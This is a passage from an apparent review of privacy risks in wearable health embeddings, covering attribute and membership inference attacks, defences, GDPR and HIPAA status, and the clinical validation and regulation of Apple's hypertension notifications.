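An attacker can infer a target's attributes without a reference sample from the target. The attacker collects embeddings from other people whose attributes are known, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to the target's embedding. Researchers use linear probes in the same way, so probe results on pulse and movement models are direct evidence about this kind of attack. On Apple's pulse embeddings, for example, linear probes predicted sex almost perfectly and antidepressant use fairly well.

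Such a classifier could do harm even though it is often wrong. Suppose that 150 of a company's 1,000 employees take antidepressants, and that the classifier's scores for users and non-users follow bell curves with the same spread. With the AUC of 0.837 that Apple's pulse embeddings achieved, a threshold that flags 5% of non-users would flag about 60 users and 43 non-users. An employer who acted on that list would expose the flagged users' medication and wrongly suspect the non-users.

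Even encoders built only to recognise people retain information about other traits. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 authentication models on eye movements, voice, typing or touch, and gait. For each model, they fitted one linear and three nonlinear classifiers to the embeddings and reported the best result.

Their largest gait data set contains accelerometer recordings from 320 men and 320 women. Across five models, the classifiers identified sex with 61.9% to 70.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With voice embeddings, accuracy was 86.1% and 94.8%. The gait results are far weaker than the probe results for Apple's pulse encoder and Sensori, which suggests that health encoders can expose more than authentication models.

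The controls in this study were fairly weak. Khan and colleagues compared sex predictions with a 50% baseline, but one typing data set has 60 men and 39 women, so always answering "male" would be right 61% of the time. The best classifier on that data set reached 69.1%. The study also reports only the best of four classifiers, which tends to inflate results when test groups are small. They conclude that every model reveals sex at above-chance rates, yet two models scored 50.2% and 50.6% on a gait data set with 53 people.

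Tai used stricter controls. The private attribute was the frequency content of each EEG window, and the classifier was tested on people whose data had not been used to fit it. Tai repeated every attack with random numbers in place of the embeddings, and again with real embeddings assigned to the wrong windows. Across eight settings with 10 to 23 people each, the correlation between predicted and true frequency content was 0.28 to 0.45 higher with correctly matched embeddings than with whichever control scored higher.

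The controls show that the information came from the embeddings. But frequency content may not count as a private attribute, because it is a basic property of the signal, and one of the encoders, LaBraM, was trained to predict it. Tai's test on sleep stages is closer to a real intrusion on privacy. A linear classifier distinguished five stages with a balanced accuracy of 51% in people it had not seen, compared with about 21% for the controls.

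Keeping the encoder secret may not prevent these attacks. Tai fitted a linear map between the embeddings of two encoders and used it to apply one encoder's attribute classifier to the other's embeddings. This worked in all six combinations, though better in some than others. Apple likewise transferred health classifiers between pulse and motion encoders for wearables. In both cases, the researchers had pairs of embeddings from the same recordings or people, which an outside attacker would have to obtain.

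### Finding out whose data trained the encoder

Knowing that someone took part in a study can reveal a diagnosis. Membership in a study of heart-failure patients, for example, reveals far more about a person's health than membership in Apple's Heart and Movement Study. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, trained four kinds of encoder separately on five public ECG collections and then tried to determine which people were in the training data.

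The attacks differ in how much access the attacker has. With the least access, the attacker sees only one score for each ten-second recording. For a masked encoder, the score is how accurately the model fills in hidden signal, which may be better for people whose data it was trained on. For a contrastive encoder, it is how similar the embeddings of two distorted copies of the recording are. A more capable attacker trains a small network on statistics of these scores from known members and non-members of the training set. An attacker with access to the embeddings measures how close a person's average embedding is to those of known members.

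The table shows the share of members detected at a threshold meant to falsely flag 1% of non-members. CHFDB contains recordings from 15 people with heart failure, and SHAREE from 139 people with high blood pressure.

| Encoder | CHFDB, score only | CHFDB, embeddings | SHAREE, score only | SHAREE, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 25.0% | 100% | 13.7% | 26.1% |
| TS2Vec (contrastive) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 27.5% |
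| Masked convolutional network | 60.0% | 42.9% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Masked transformer | 62.5% | 14.3% | 0% | 5.8% |

Detection was much less successful in the larger group, especially when the attacker saw only scores. The small trained network raised detection in SHAREE to 12–25%, so showing the attacker only scores did not remove the risk. For the masked encoders in CHFDB, the scores exposed more than the embeddings.

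These rates probably overstate how well the attacks detect membership. The non-members came from other ECG collections, recorded with different equipment and often at different sampling rates. An attacker could succeed by recognising the collection, and a new patient recorded on the same equipment might be mistaken for a member. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that identifying the institution is itself a privacy risk. The smallest groups are also too small to measure a 1% false-alarm rate, which takes at least 100 non-members, because the test used about as many non-members as members.

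Tai's membership tests on EEG gave AUCs of 0.50 to 0.70, but most of them concerned the data used to train a small classifier on top of the embeddings, not the encoder's training data.

No comparable test on a pulse or accelerometer encoder appears to exist. One person's data probably has less influence on an encoder trained on 170,000 people than on one trained on 139, but this is an inference from the ECG results. Apple could test this properly by using its 30,000 held-out participants as non-members, since they had the same devices and recruitment as the members.

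### What the defences cost

Processing data on the device protects privacy most completely, provided that the embedding stays there too. This need not reduce accuracy if the full encoder fits on the device. Apple's 2023 pulse encoder has 3.3 million parameters, or about 13 megabytes at four bytes each. If the device uploads embeddings, anyone with access to them on the server can still try to link them to individuals and infer private attributes. Uploading only a health prediction would expose only that prediction.

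Nebeker and colleagues recommend using on-device processing differently, with the device sending summaries such as step counts instead of raw movement data. They don't measure how much accuracy this would lose, but the loss could be large, since coarser input was the main reason for LSM-2's sharp drop in performance on the OpenMHC benchmark.

Another approach is to remove a private attribute from the embeddings, and Khan and colleagues tested four methods for doing this. IVE removes directions linked to the attribute, HSIC reduces the statistical dependence on it, and PASS and AED train a network to hide it while preserving identity. The table shows two of the gait models from the study with 640 people. The equal error rate measures how accurately people can still be identified from the embeddings, and lower is better.

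| Method | Model FG-FCN: error rate | FG-FCN: sex identified | Model FG-RN: error rate | FG-RN: sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 69.5% |
| HSIC | 5.5% | 53.5% | 9.1% | 59.4% |
| AED | 5.8% | 69.8% | 10.3% | 55.8% |
| IVE | 5.9% | 66.9% | 10.4% | 68.8% |
| PASS | 7.9% | 72.8% | 9.7% | 69.2% |

HSIC nearly hid sex from both linear and nonlinear classifiers in the first model without making recognition worse. AED worked better in the second model. Hiding an attribute can also severely damage recognition. In a model that combines touch and motion signals, IVE lowered the accuracy for sex from 63.5% to 55.4% but raised the recognition error rate from 12.2% to 44.7%, which is close to guessing. Khan and colleagues conclude that success depends more on how the attribute is arranged in the embedding space than on how easily a classifier can predict it. A developer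 therefore has to test each encoder separately.

Methods that delete only linear directions are weaker against a nonlinear attacker, as Sharma's test with age in medical images showed. Deletion also protects only the attributes chosen for removal, so hiding sex does not hide pregnancy or medication. Some attributes, such as age, overlap with the disease information that a health model needs.

Adding random noise to embeddings protects identity better than attributes. In Tai's tests, strong noise reduced correct linkage among 20 people to between 17% and 26%, depending on the encoder, but left frequency content partly readable. On a simpler task, telling sleep from waking, the same noise lowered balanced accuracy from 91% to 80%. An attacker who knew the noise level and gave less weight to the noisiest coordinates recovered about two percentage points of that loss.

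Noise offers much less protection when an attacker has many embeddings from one person. If the noise is independent for each minute, averaging the embeddings from 140 minutes divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{140} \approx 11.8$, so a standard deviation of 2 would shrink to 0.17. To prevent this, a company would have to add noise to the average itself and never release a second version with fresh noise.

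Tai also tested differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on training and adds noise to the updates. At settings that preserved accuracy, it barely reduced the attacker's ability to predict sleep stages. This was inevitable because Tai applied the method to a classifier trained on the embeddings and left the embeddings unchanged. The private attribute was also the sleep label the classifier was supposed to predict, so no defence could have hidden it without ruining the classifier.

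Training the encoder with differential privacy would address membership inference more directly. It would not prevent linkage or attribute inference, which also work on people whose data was not in the training set. Wang and colleagues suggest differentially private training as a possible defence but did not test it.

Limits on sharing data and code preserve a model's accuracy but make the model harder for outsiders to check. Thukral and colleagues, at Samsung, removed identifying fields from their pulse data and withheld both the data and the full source code, citing data-use agreements and internal policy. Hallaj and colleagues describe a compromise used by AI-READI, an American diabetes study, which requires researchers to verify their identity, agree not to re-identify anyone, and publicly state what they plan to do with the data. The study also watermarks each file to identify who downloaded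 it.

AI-READI's public data set leaves out sex, ethnicity and medication, but probes may recover some of this information from the remaining signals. Nebeker and colleagues note that most data agreements have no effective way to enforce rules against re-identification.

### The legal status of embeddings

Neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, mentions embeddings, so the legal status of embeddings depends on more general definitions. The GDPR covers information about anyone who is identified or could be identified by means someone is reasonably likely to use. This clearly includes an embedding stored with a user account.

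Hallaj and colleagues explain that the GDPR still treats data as personal when names are replaced with codes (pseudonymisation), while truly anonymous data falls outside the law. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that pseudonymised data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. For embeddings, this depends largely on whether the recipient could obtain reference samples.

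Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Biometric data can come from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so an embedding used to unlock a watch by recognising the wearer's pulse would probably qualify. If a company used the same embedding only to estimate the risk of heart disease, it would more naturally count as health data.

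HIPAA mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't apply to data that a watch maker collects directly from customers. A hospital can share health data more freely once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, or once an expert has certified that the risk of re-identification is very small. The 18 kinds include biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, and any other unique identifying characteristic. An embedding that singles out a patient could arguably fall under either of these two kinds. Hallaj and colleagues report that institutions interpret the list differently, and that researchers have not traditionally treated fitness-tracker signals or ECGs as identifiers.

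State laws fill part of the gap for consumer devices, but they differ widely. Illinois's biometric privacy law lists fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand and face, but not pulse or gait. Washington's My Health My Data Act explicitly includes gait patterns that identify a person. It also covers health information that a company infers with machine learning, so a pregnancy prediction made from a watch embedding could count as health data even if the user never entered anything about pregnancy.

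## Use in consumer health features and medical regulation

At least one commercially available feature uses the same design as the research described so far. In September 2025 Apple introduced hypertension notifications, which warn smartwatch wearers that they may have high blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration's clearance document, FDA (2025), and a validation paper from Apple (2025) describe the feature as combining a self-supervised encoder with a linear model.

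### How hypertension notifications work

The watch records the pulse for 60 seconds about every two hours, provided the wearer is sitting still. An encoder, which Apple calls a feature extractor, turns each recording into features. Apple trained it on unlabelled recordings from more than 86,000 people, without blood pressure data. Linear models then compute a risk score for each recording. Apple fitted these models on data from more than 9,800 people who had also measured their blood pressure at home. The phone discards scores from recordings made during sleep, averages the rest over 30 days, and sends a notification if the average exceeds a threshold.

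If nothing further transforms the linear scores, averaging them is the same as scoring the person's average embedding, so the product would be a linear probe on that embedding. Apple hasn't disclosed whether the encoder is one of those in its research papers or which features of the pulse wave raise the score.

According to the FDA, the data sets used in development had matching levels of disease severity, but in Apple's table, 33% of the people in the training and validation sets had hypertension, compared with 64% in the test set. The final clinical study was separate, so this discrepancy doesn't affect its results.

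### The clinical study

Apple enrolled 2,229 adults who had never been diagnosed with hypertension. It recruited some of them because of earlier blood pressure readings or other risk factors. For 30 days they wore the watch and measured their blood pressure twice a day with an upper-arm cuff. The study defined hypertension as an average of at least 130 mmHg systolic or 80 mmHg diastolic. The main analysis covers the 1,863 people with enough data.

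| Average home blood pressure (mmHg) | People | Alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
| Elevated: 120–129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension: 130–134 or 80–84 | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension: at least 135 or 85 | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

The feature alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. Apple describes the sensitivity as "nearly half", which overstates it somewhat. But the share of people alerted rises steadily with blood pressure, and more than half of the false alarms were in people with elevated blood pressure.

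This is consistent with the finding that pulse models estimate blood pressure poorly, because the feature never gives a blood pressure reading. It only has to separate people with persistently high pressure from the rest, and it can use a month of recordings to do so.

The results also depend on the definition of hypertension. European guidelines set the threshold for home readings at 135/85, so only the stage 2 group would count as hypertensive. Sensitivity would then be 53.7%, but the 90 alerts in the stage 1 group would become false alarms, lowering specificity to 88.1%.

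One figure in Apple's description of the participants must be wrong. Apple reports that women made up 43.1% of the 2,229 people enrolled and 54.5% of the 1,863 analysed, which would mean about 961 women in the full group and 1,015 in a subset of it.

### Right alerts, false alarms and missed cases

The table applies the study's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 users, for three assumed rates of undiagnosed hypertension.

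| Rate of undiagnosed hypertension | Rightly alerted | Wrongly alerted | Missed | Chance of hypertension after an alert | Chance without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 412 | 693 | 588 | 37% | 7% |
| 20% | 824 | 616 | 1,176 | 57% | 14% |
| 40% | 1,648 | 462 | 2,352 | 78% | 30% |

If 20% of users have hypertension, the feature misses more of them than it finds, and about four in ten alerts are false. In the clinical study, 71% of alerts were correct, but 31.4% of participants had hypertension, partly because Apple sought out people at risk. The share of correct alerts will be lower among users who are younger and healthier than the study group.

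University of Utah Health (2026) reports an estimated 30 million Apple Watch users in the United States and 200 million worldwide. Some of them don't have a compatible watch or aren't eligible for the feature. If 3 million people used the feature and 20% of them had undiagnosed hypertension, it would correctly alert about 247,000, wrongly alert 185,000 and miss 353,000.

A false alarm should be fairly easy to resolve, because the user can check it directly with a blood pressure cuff. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, the alert encourages users to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult a doctor. Some users will react more anxiously, however. *An Apple (Watch) a Day*, from Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, cites a 2020 case in which atrial fibrillation notifications led to repeated, unnecessary emergency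 and clinic visits.

### What a silent watch means

The absence of an alert is only weak evidence that someone's blood pressure is normal. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) reports that getting no alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 0.64 (the negative likelihood ratio), while an alert multiplies them by 5.35. For someone with a 20% chance of hypertension, getting no alert lowers that chance to about 14%. Both ratios come from a research letter in the medical journal JAMA. The University of Pennsylvania, where the letter's lead author works, warns that getting no alert could give people false confidence.

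The watch also sends no notification when it has too little data. The clinical study's main analysis did not include 16% of the people enrolled, mostly because of insufficient watch or cuff data or serious departures from the study's procedures. A user who rarely wears the watch cannot easily tell whether the absence of a notification is a reassuring result or reflects too little data.

Several months without an alert may add little reassurance that a user doesn't have hypertension. FDA describes a second study that covered six separate 30-day periods over two years. Among 187 people without hypertension, 86.4% received no alert in any period. If false alarms were independent from month to month, at the first study's specificity of 92.3%, the figure would be only $0.923^6 \approx 62\%$. False alarms therefore tend to recur in the same people, presumably because of some lasting feature of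 their pulse. Misses probably recur for similar reasons, so someone with hypertension who gets no alert one month is likely to get none the next. The clearance summary doesn't include long-term sensitivity, which would settle whether misses recur this way.

Measuring blood pressure with a cuff is still advisable. According to University of Utah Health, current guidelines recommend screening every year from age 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without additional risk factors.

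### Readiness scores and Health Age

In September 2026, Apple (2026) announced two further features without disclosing what kind of model either uses. Readiness is a daily score from 0 to 10, based on recent activity, vital signs and sleep, with advice ranging from "Recover" to "Go For It". Apple developed the scoring algorithm with data from its Heart and Movement Study, which also supplied the training data for its published encoders, but this doesn't show that the score uses one.

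Apple's Health Age compares a user's measurements with those expected for their real age. It can draw on estimated fitness, resting heart rate, sleep and heart rate variability, and users can add blood test results. All the inputs Apple names are already summary values, so either a simple formula or a large neural network could produce the score. Apple hasn't said whether Health Age uses PpgAge, its research model for estimating age from the pulse.

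Apple's PpgAge estimates a person's age from wearable sensor data. Researchers use the gap between estimated and real age, $\hat{a} - a$, as a sign of faster or slower ageing. A perfect age predictor would give everyone a gap of zero and reveal nothing about their health, so accuracy alone doesn't make an age estimate a good health measure. The gap is informative only if the model's errors are related to health. *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them* reports that Apple found associations between the PpgAge gap and cardiometabolic disease, smoking, exercise and sleep, but objects that outsiders can't check them because neither Apple's models nor the data are public.

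Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, argue that a health age should consist of things people can change. Their Coachable Health Age uses resting heart rate, daily steps, sleep duration and minutes of exercise. For each one, published studies provide a hazard ratio $r_j$, the factor by which it multiplies the risk of heart and metabolic disease. If risk grows exponentially with age at rate $\gamma$, the basic calculation is

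$$\text{health age} = a + \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_j \ln r_j .$$

If risk doubles every eight years ($\gamma = 0.087$), someone whose habits raise their risk by 20% would have a health age about 2.1 years above their real age. Anyone can see how much each habit contributed.

The score had a correlation of 0.51 with a modified version of Life's Essential 8, the American Heart Association's measure of heart health. Wearable models trained to predict age reached only 0.14. The comparison probably favours the new score, because the standard version of Life's Essential 8 includes activity and sleep. The score is transparent, but in a test on 14,663 people it did little to improve predictions of new disease. Adding it to age, sex and BMI raised the C-index from 0.649 to 0.654.

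Google's earlier work shows how age can account for an apparent health signal. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* reports that deep sleep and heart rate variability were associated with kidney function, but that no wearable measure was significantly associated with it after adjustment for age and gender.

### Where the United States draws the line

US rules depend mainly on what a product is for and what its maker claims, not on the kind of model inside it. FDA's *General Wellness* guidance, issued on January 6, 2026, covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Such a product may use an optical sensor to estimate heart rate variability or blood pressure, as long as the result is used only for wellness. Values that resemble clinical measurements need validation. The product must not name a disease to the user, apply diagnostic thresholds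 or guide treatment.

A wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, as long as it doesn't name a condition or call the result abnormal. The same encoder and score could therefore be used in a medical device that warns of possible hypertension or in a wellness product with a vaguer message. The vaguer message wouldn't need a clinical trial, although it might worry the same people.

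The claims a company makes about a wellness product can cause it to be regulated as a medical device. In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about its Blood Pressure Insights feature. According to the National Law Review, the FDA objected to the daily blood pressure estimates and the description "medical grade".

Readiness clearly fits the wellness category. Health Age is closer to the category's boundary because it accepts laboratory values such as A1C and appears beside assessments of heart and metabolic health. Apple didn't give the regulatory status of either feature in its announcement. According to the guidance, inclusion in the wellness category doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

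The hypertension notification feature is a medical device, and its clearance shows what evidence the agency accepts. The public summary describes the training and clinical results in detail but does not identify the pulse features that lead to an alert. Japan's regulator also approved the feature in November 2025, according to PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026).

Apple reported subgroup results as ratios, adjusted for differences in blood pressure and demographics. Sensitivity was 31% lower in people under 60 than in older people, and 33% lower in people with a BMI of 30 or less than in heavier people. The agency judged this acceptable because older and heavier people are at higher risk. The ratio of sensitivity in people with lighter skin to that in people with darker skin was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.47, which rules out a very large disadvantage for darker skin but not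 a substantial one. Sensitivity was also 41% higher in Hispanic participants than in others, a significant difference that the summary's discussion omits.

A predetermined change control plan lets Apple make certain updates without a new application. Apple may retrain the model, change how it processes the pulse signal, add demographic inputs or alter the rule for sending alerts. The model can't keep learning from users after release. Apple must show that no new version performs worse than the original by more than a set margin. Comparing every version with the original prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed across updates.

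In a 30-day test of new hardware, participants wear a watch on each wrist and swap the two on day 15. The watches Apple announced in September 2026 have a new optical sensor with larger green LEDs, but Apple didn't say in its announcement how it tested hypertension notifications on them.

### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, excludes software intended only for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs diagnosis or monitors the body generally needs review by an independent assessor, called a notified body, before it goes on sale.

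The AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs such a review. Under the original text, the high-risk duties apply to these products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A December 2025 proposal would remove medical devices from the direct scope of those duties. As of December 2026, the Medical Device Regulation applies in full, but the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices do not yet apply.

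| Rules | Explanation | Subgroup testing | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wellness guidance | No requirement | No requirement | No prior review |
| US clearance of hypertension notifications | Design described, but not the pulse features behind an alert | Ratios for age, sex, race, ethnicity, BMI and skin tone | Agreed changes, tested against the first release |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Instructions, limits and performance, but no account of the model's internal features | Clinical evidence for the intended users | Notified body reviews significant changes |
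| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Enough information for deployers to interpret the output | Representative data, and performance for specific groups where appropriate | New assessment for substantial changes not planned in advance |

Even the AI Act would do little to ensure that the person wearing the watch gets an explanation of an alert. Its transparency duty is owed to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system privately. Its separate right to an explanation applies to listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and being a medical device doesn't put a product on that list.

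US law can exempt some software for clinicians from medical device rules if the clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises that "black box" software is more likely to count as a device. The exemption excludes software that analyses signals from sensors, so it wouldn't cover a pulse encoder, however transparent.

### Explanation or validation

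Regulators have so far relied mainly on clinical validation, and the case for this is strong for hypertension notifications. The validation study tested the entire product, from sensor to final alert, against the cuff readings that define the condition. Each alert also leads to a direct blood pressure check, so knowing which component raised the score would rarely change what the user should do next. Medicine has long used treatments such as lithium because trials showed they were effective, even though doctors didn't fully understand how they worked.

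A legal duty to explain could also make products worse. The components that researchers find in a model may depend on the decomposition method or even the random seed. A company could attach a plausible name, such as "arterial stiffness", to a component that mostly tracks age, and users might trust the product's alerts more than they should. The company might instead choose a simpler model that is easy to explain but misses more disease.

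One argument for requiring interpretability is that any single study is limited. Apple's study covered fewer than 2,000 people for a month, but millions of people may use the feature for years. The study also doesn't show why the same people keep getting false alarms. At equal blood pressure, the feature is more likely to alert older and heavier people. That could reflect real arterial damage, as Apple suggests, or the score could partly be a proxy for age and weight. The second possibility would matter most to young, slim people with hypertension, whom doctors are also less likely to suspect of having it. Subgroup testing revealed this pattern because Apple had recorded age and BMI, but it can't reveal reliance on a trait that nobody recorded.

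The argument for interpretability is stronger for Health Age because no instrument measures biological age directly, as a cuff measures blood pressure. A study can show only that the score is associated with disease or with other scores, so users and doctors need to know what goes into it. Russell Bowler of the Cleveland Clinic makes a related point in *Sorting Science From Marketing in the Era of Data-Driven Biological Aging Clocks*, that a wearable may measure cardiovascular fitness, which isn't the same as cardiovascular age and may provide little information about the brain.

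A reasonable rule would depend on the product. If there is an accepted reference measurement and confirmation is cheap, clinical validation should be enough for a product to go on sale. If neither is true, the maker should at least disclose the inputs and how much each affects the score. In both cases, the maker could use component checks internally to detect problems between trials, without showing users an explanation for each alert.

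### What component checks could catch

A change of sensor is the most promising case. *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker* compared a ring with a fingertip sensor in 160 healthy adults who wore both overnight. One measure of the reflected pulse wave had a correlation with age of 0.58 at the fingertip but only 0.22 on the ring. Yet a deep learning model's average error in estimating age was similar, at 6.28 and 7.25 years. A model's accuracy can therefore be similar on two sensors even when a particular feature's correlation with age differs greatly between them.

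Suppose that a new sensor shifts one component by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the difference between two watches on the same person varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, while allowing for tests of 256 components, researchers would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(3.73 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5^2}{0.2^2} \approx 130$$

people, and no blood pressure readings. By comparison, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 41% to 36% would take about 1,500 people with hypertension in each of two separate groups. The two-watch design reduces that number, but everyone would still need a month of cuff readings.

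Component checks could also reveal errors that cancel out in an overall result. Suppose healthy people's scores follow a bell curve, and a new sensor raises the scores of half of them by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers the scores of the other half by the same amount. The false-alarm rate would rise from 7.7% to 13.0% in the first half and fall to 4.2% in the second. The overall rate would rise only to 8.6%, and researchers running a study of Apple's size could easily mistake that increase for chance variation. Subgroup testing would find the problem only if the split followed a recorded trait. Comparing each person's components on the two watches would reveal it, as long as researchers looked at the spread of the differences and not just their average.

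When a model is used in a new population, unusual activations could give an early warning before anyone has collected medical labels. Checking for them might have raised doubts about AI-PPG Age before anyone relied on its estimates for surgical patients. The check could show that the patients' recordings differed from the training data, but not how wrong the estimates would be.

Other failures would leave the components looking normal. If smoking were more common in a new population, a component for stiff arteries might more often reflect smoking than high blood pressure. Its activations could stay within the usual range while more of the alerts became false, and only new cuff readings would show the increase. Checking the components also cannot recover hypertension that leaves no trace in the embedding, correct a badly chosen threshold, or show whether the absence of an alert discourages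 people from getting their blood pressure measured.

Apple could add component checks to its existing two-watch test with little extra work, because the test already produces paired recordings from the same people. The public summary of Apple's change plan lists only performance comparisons.
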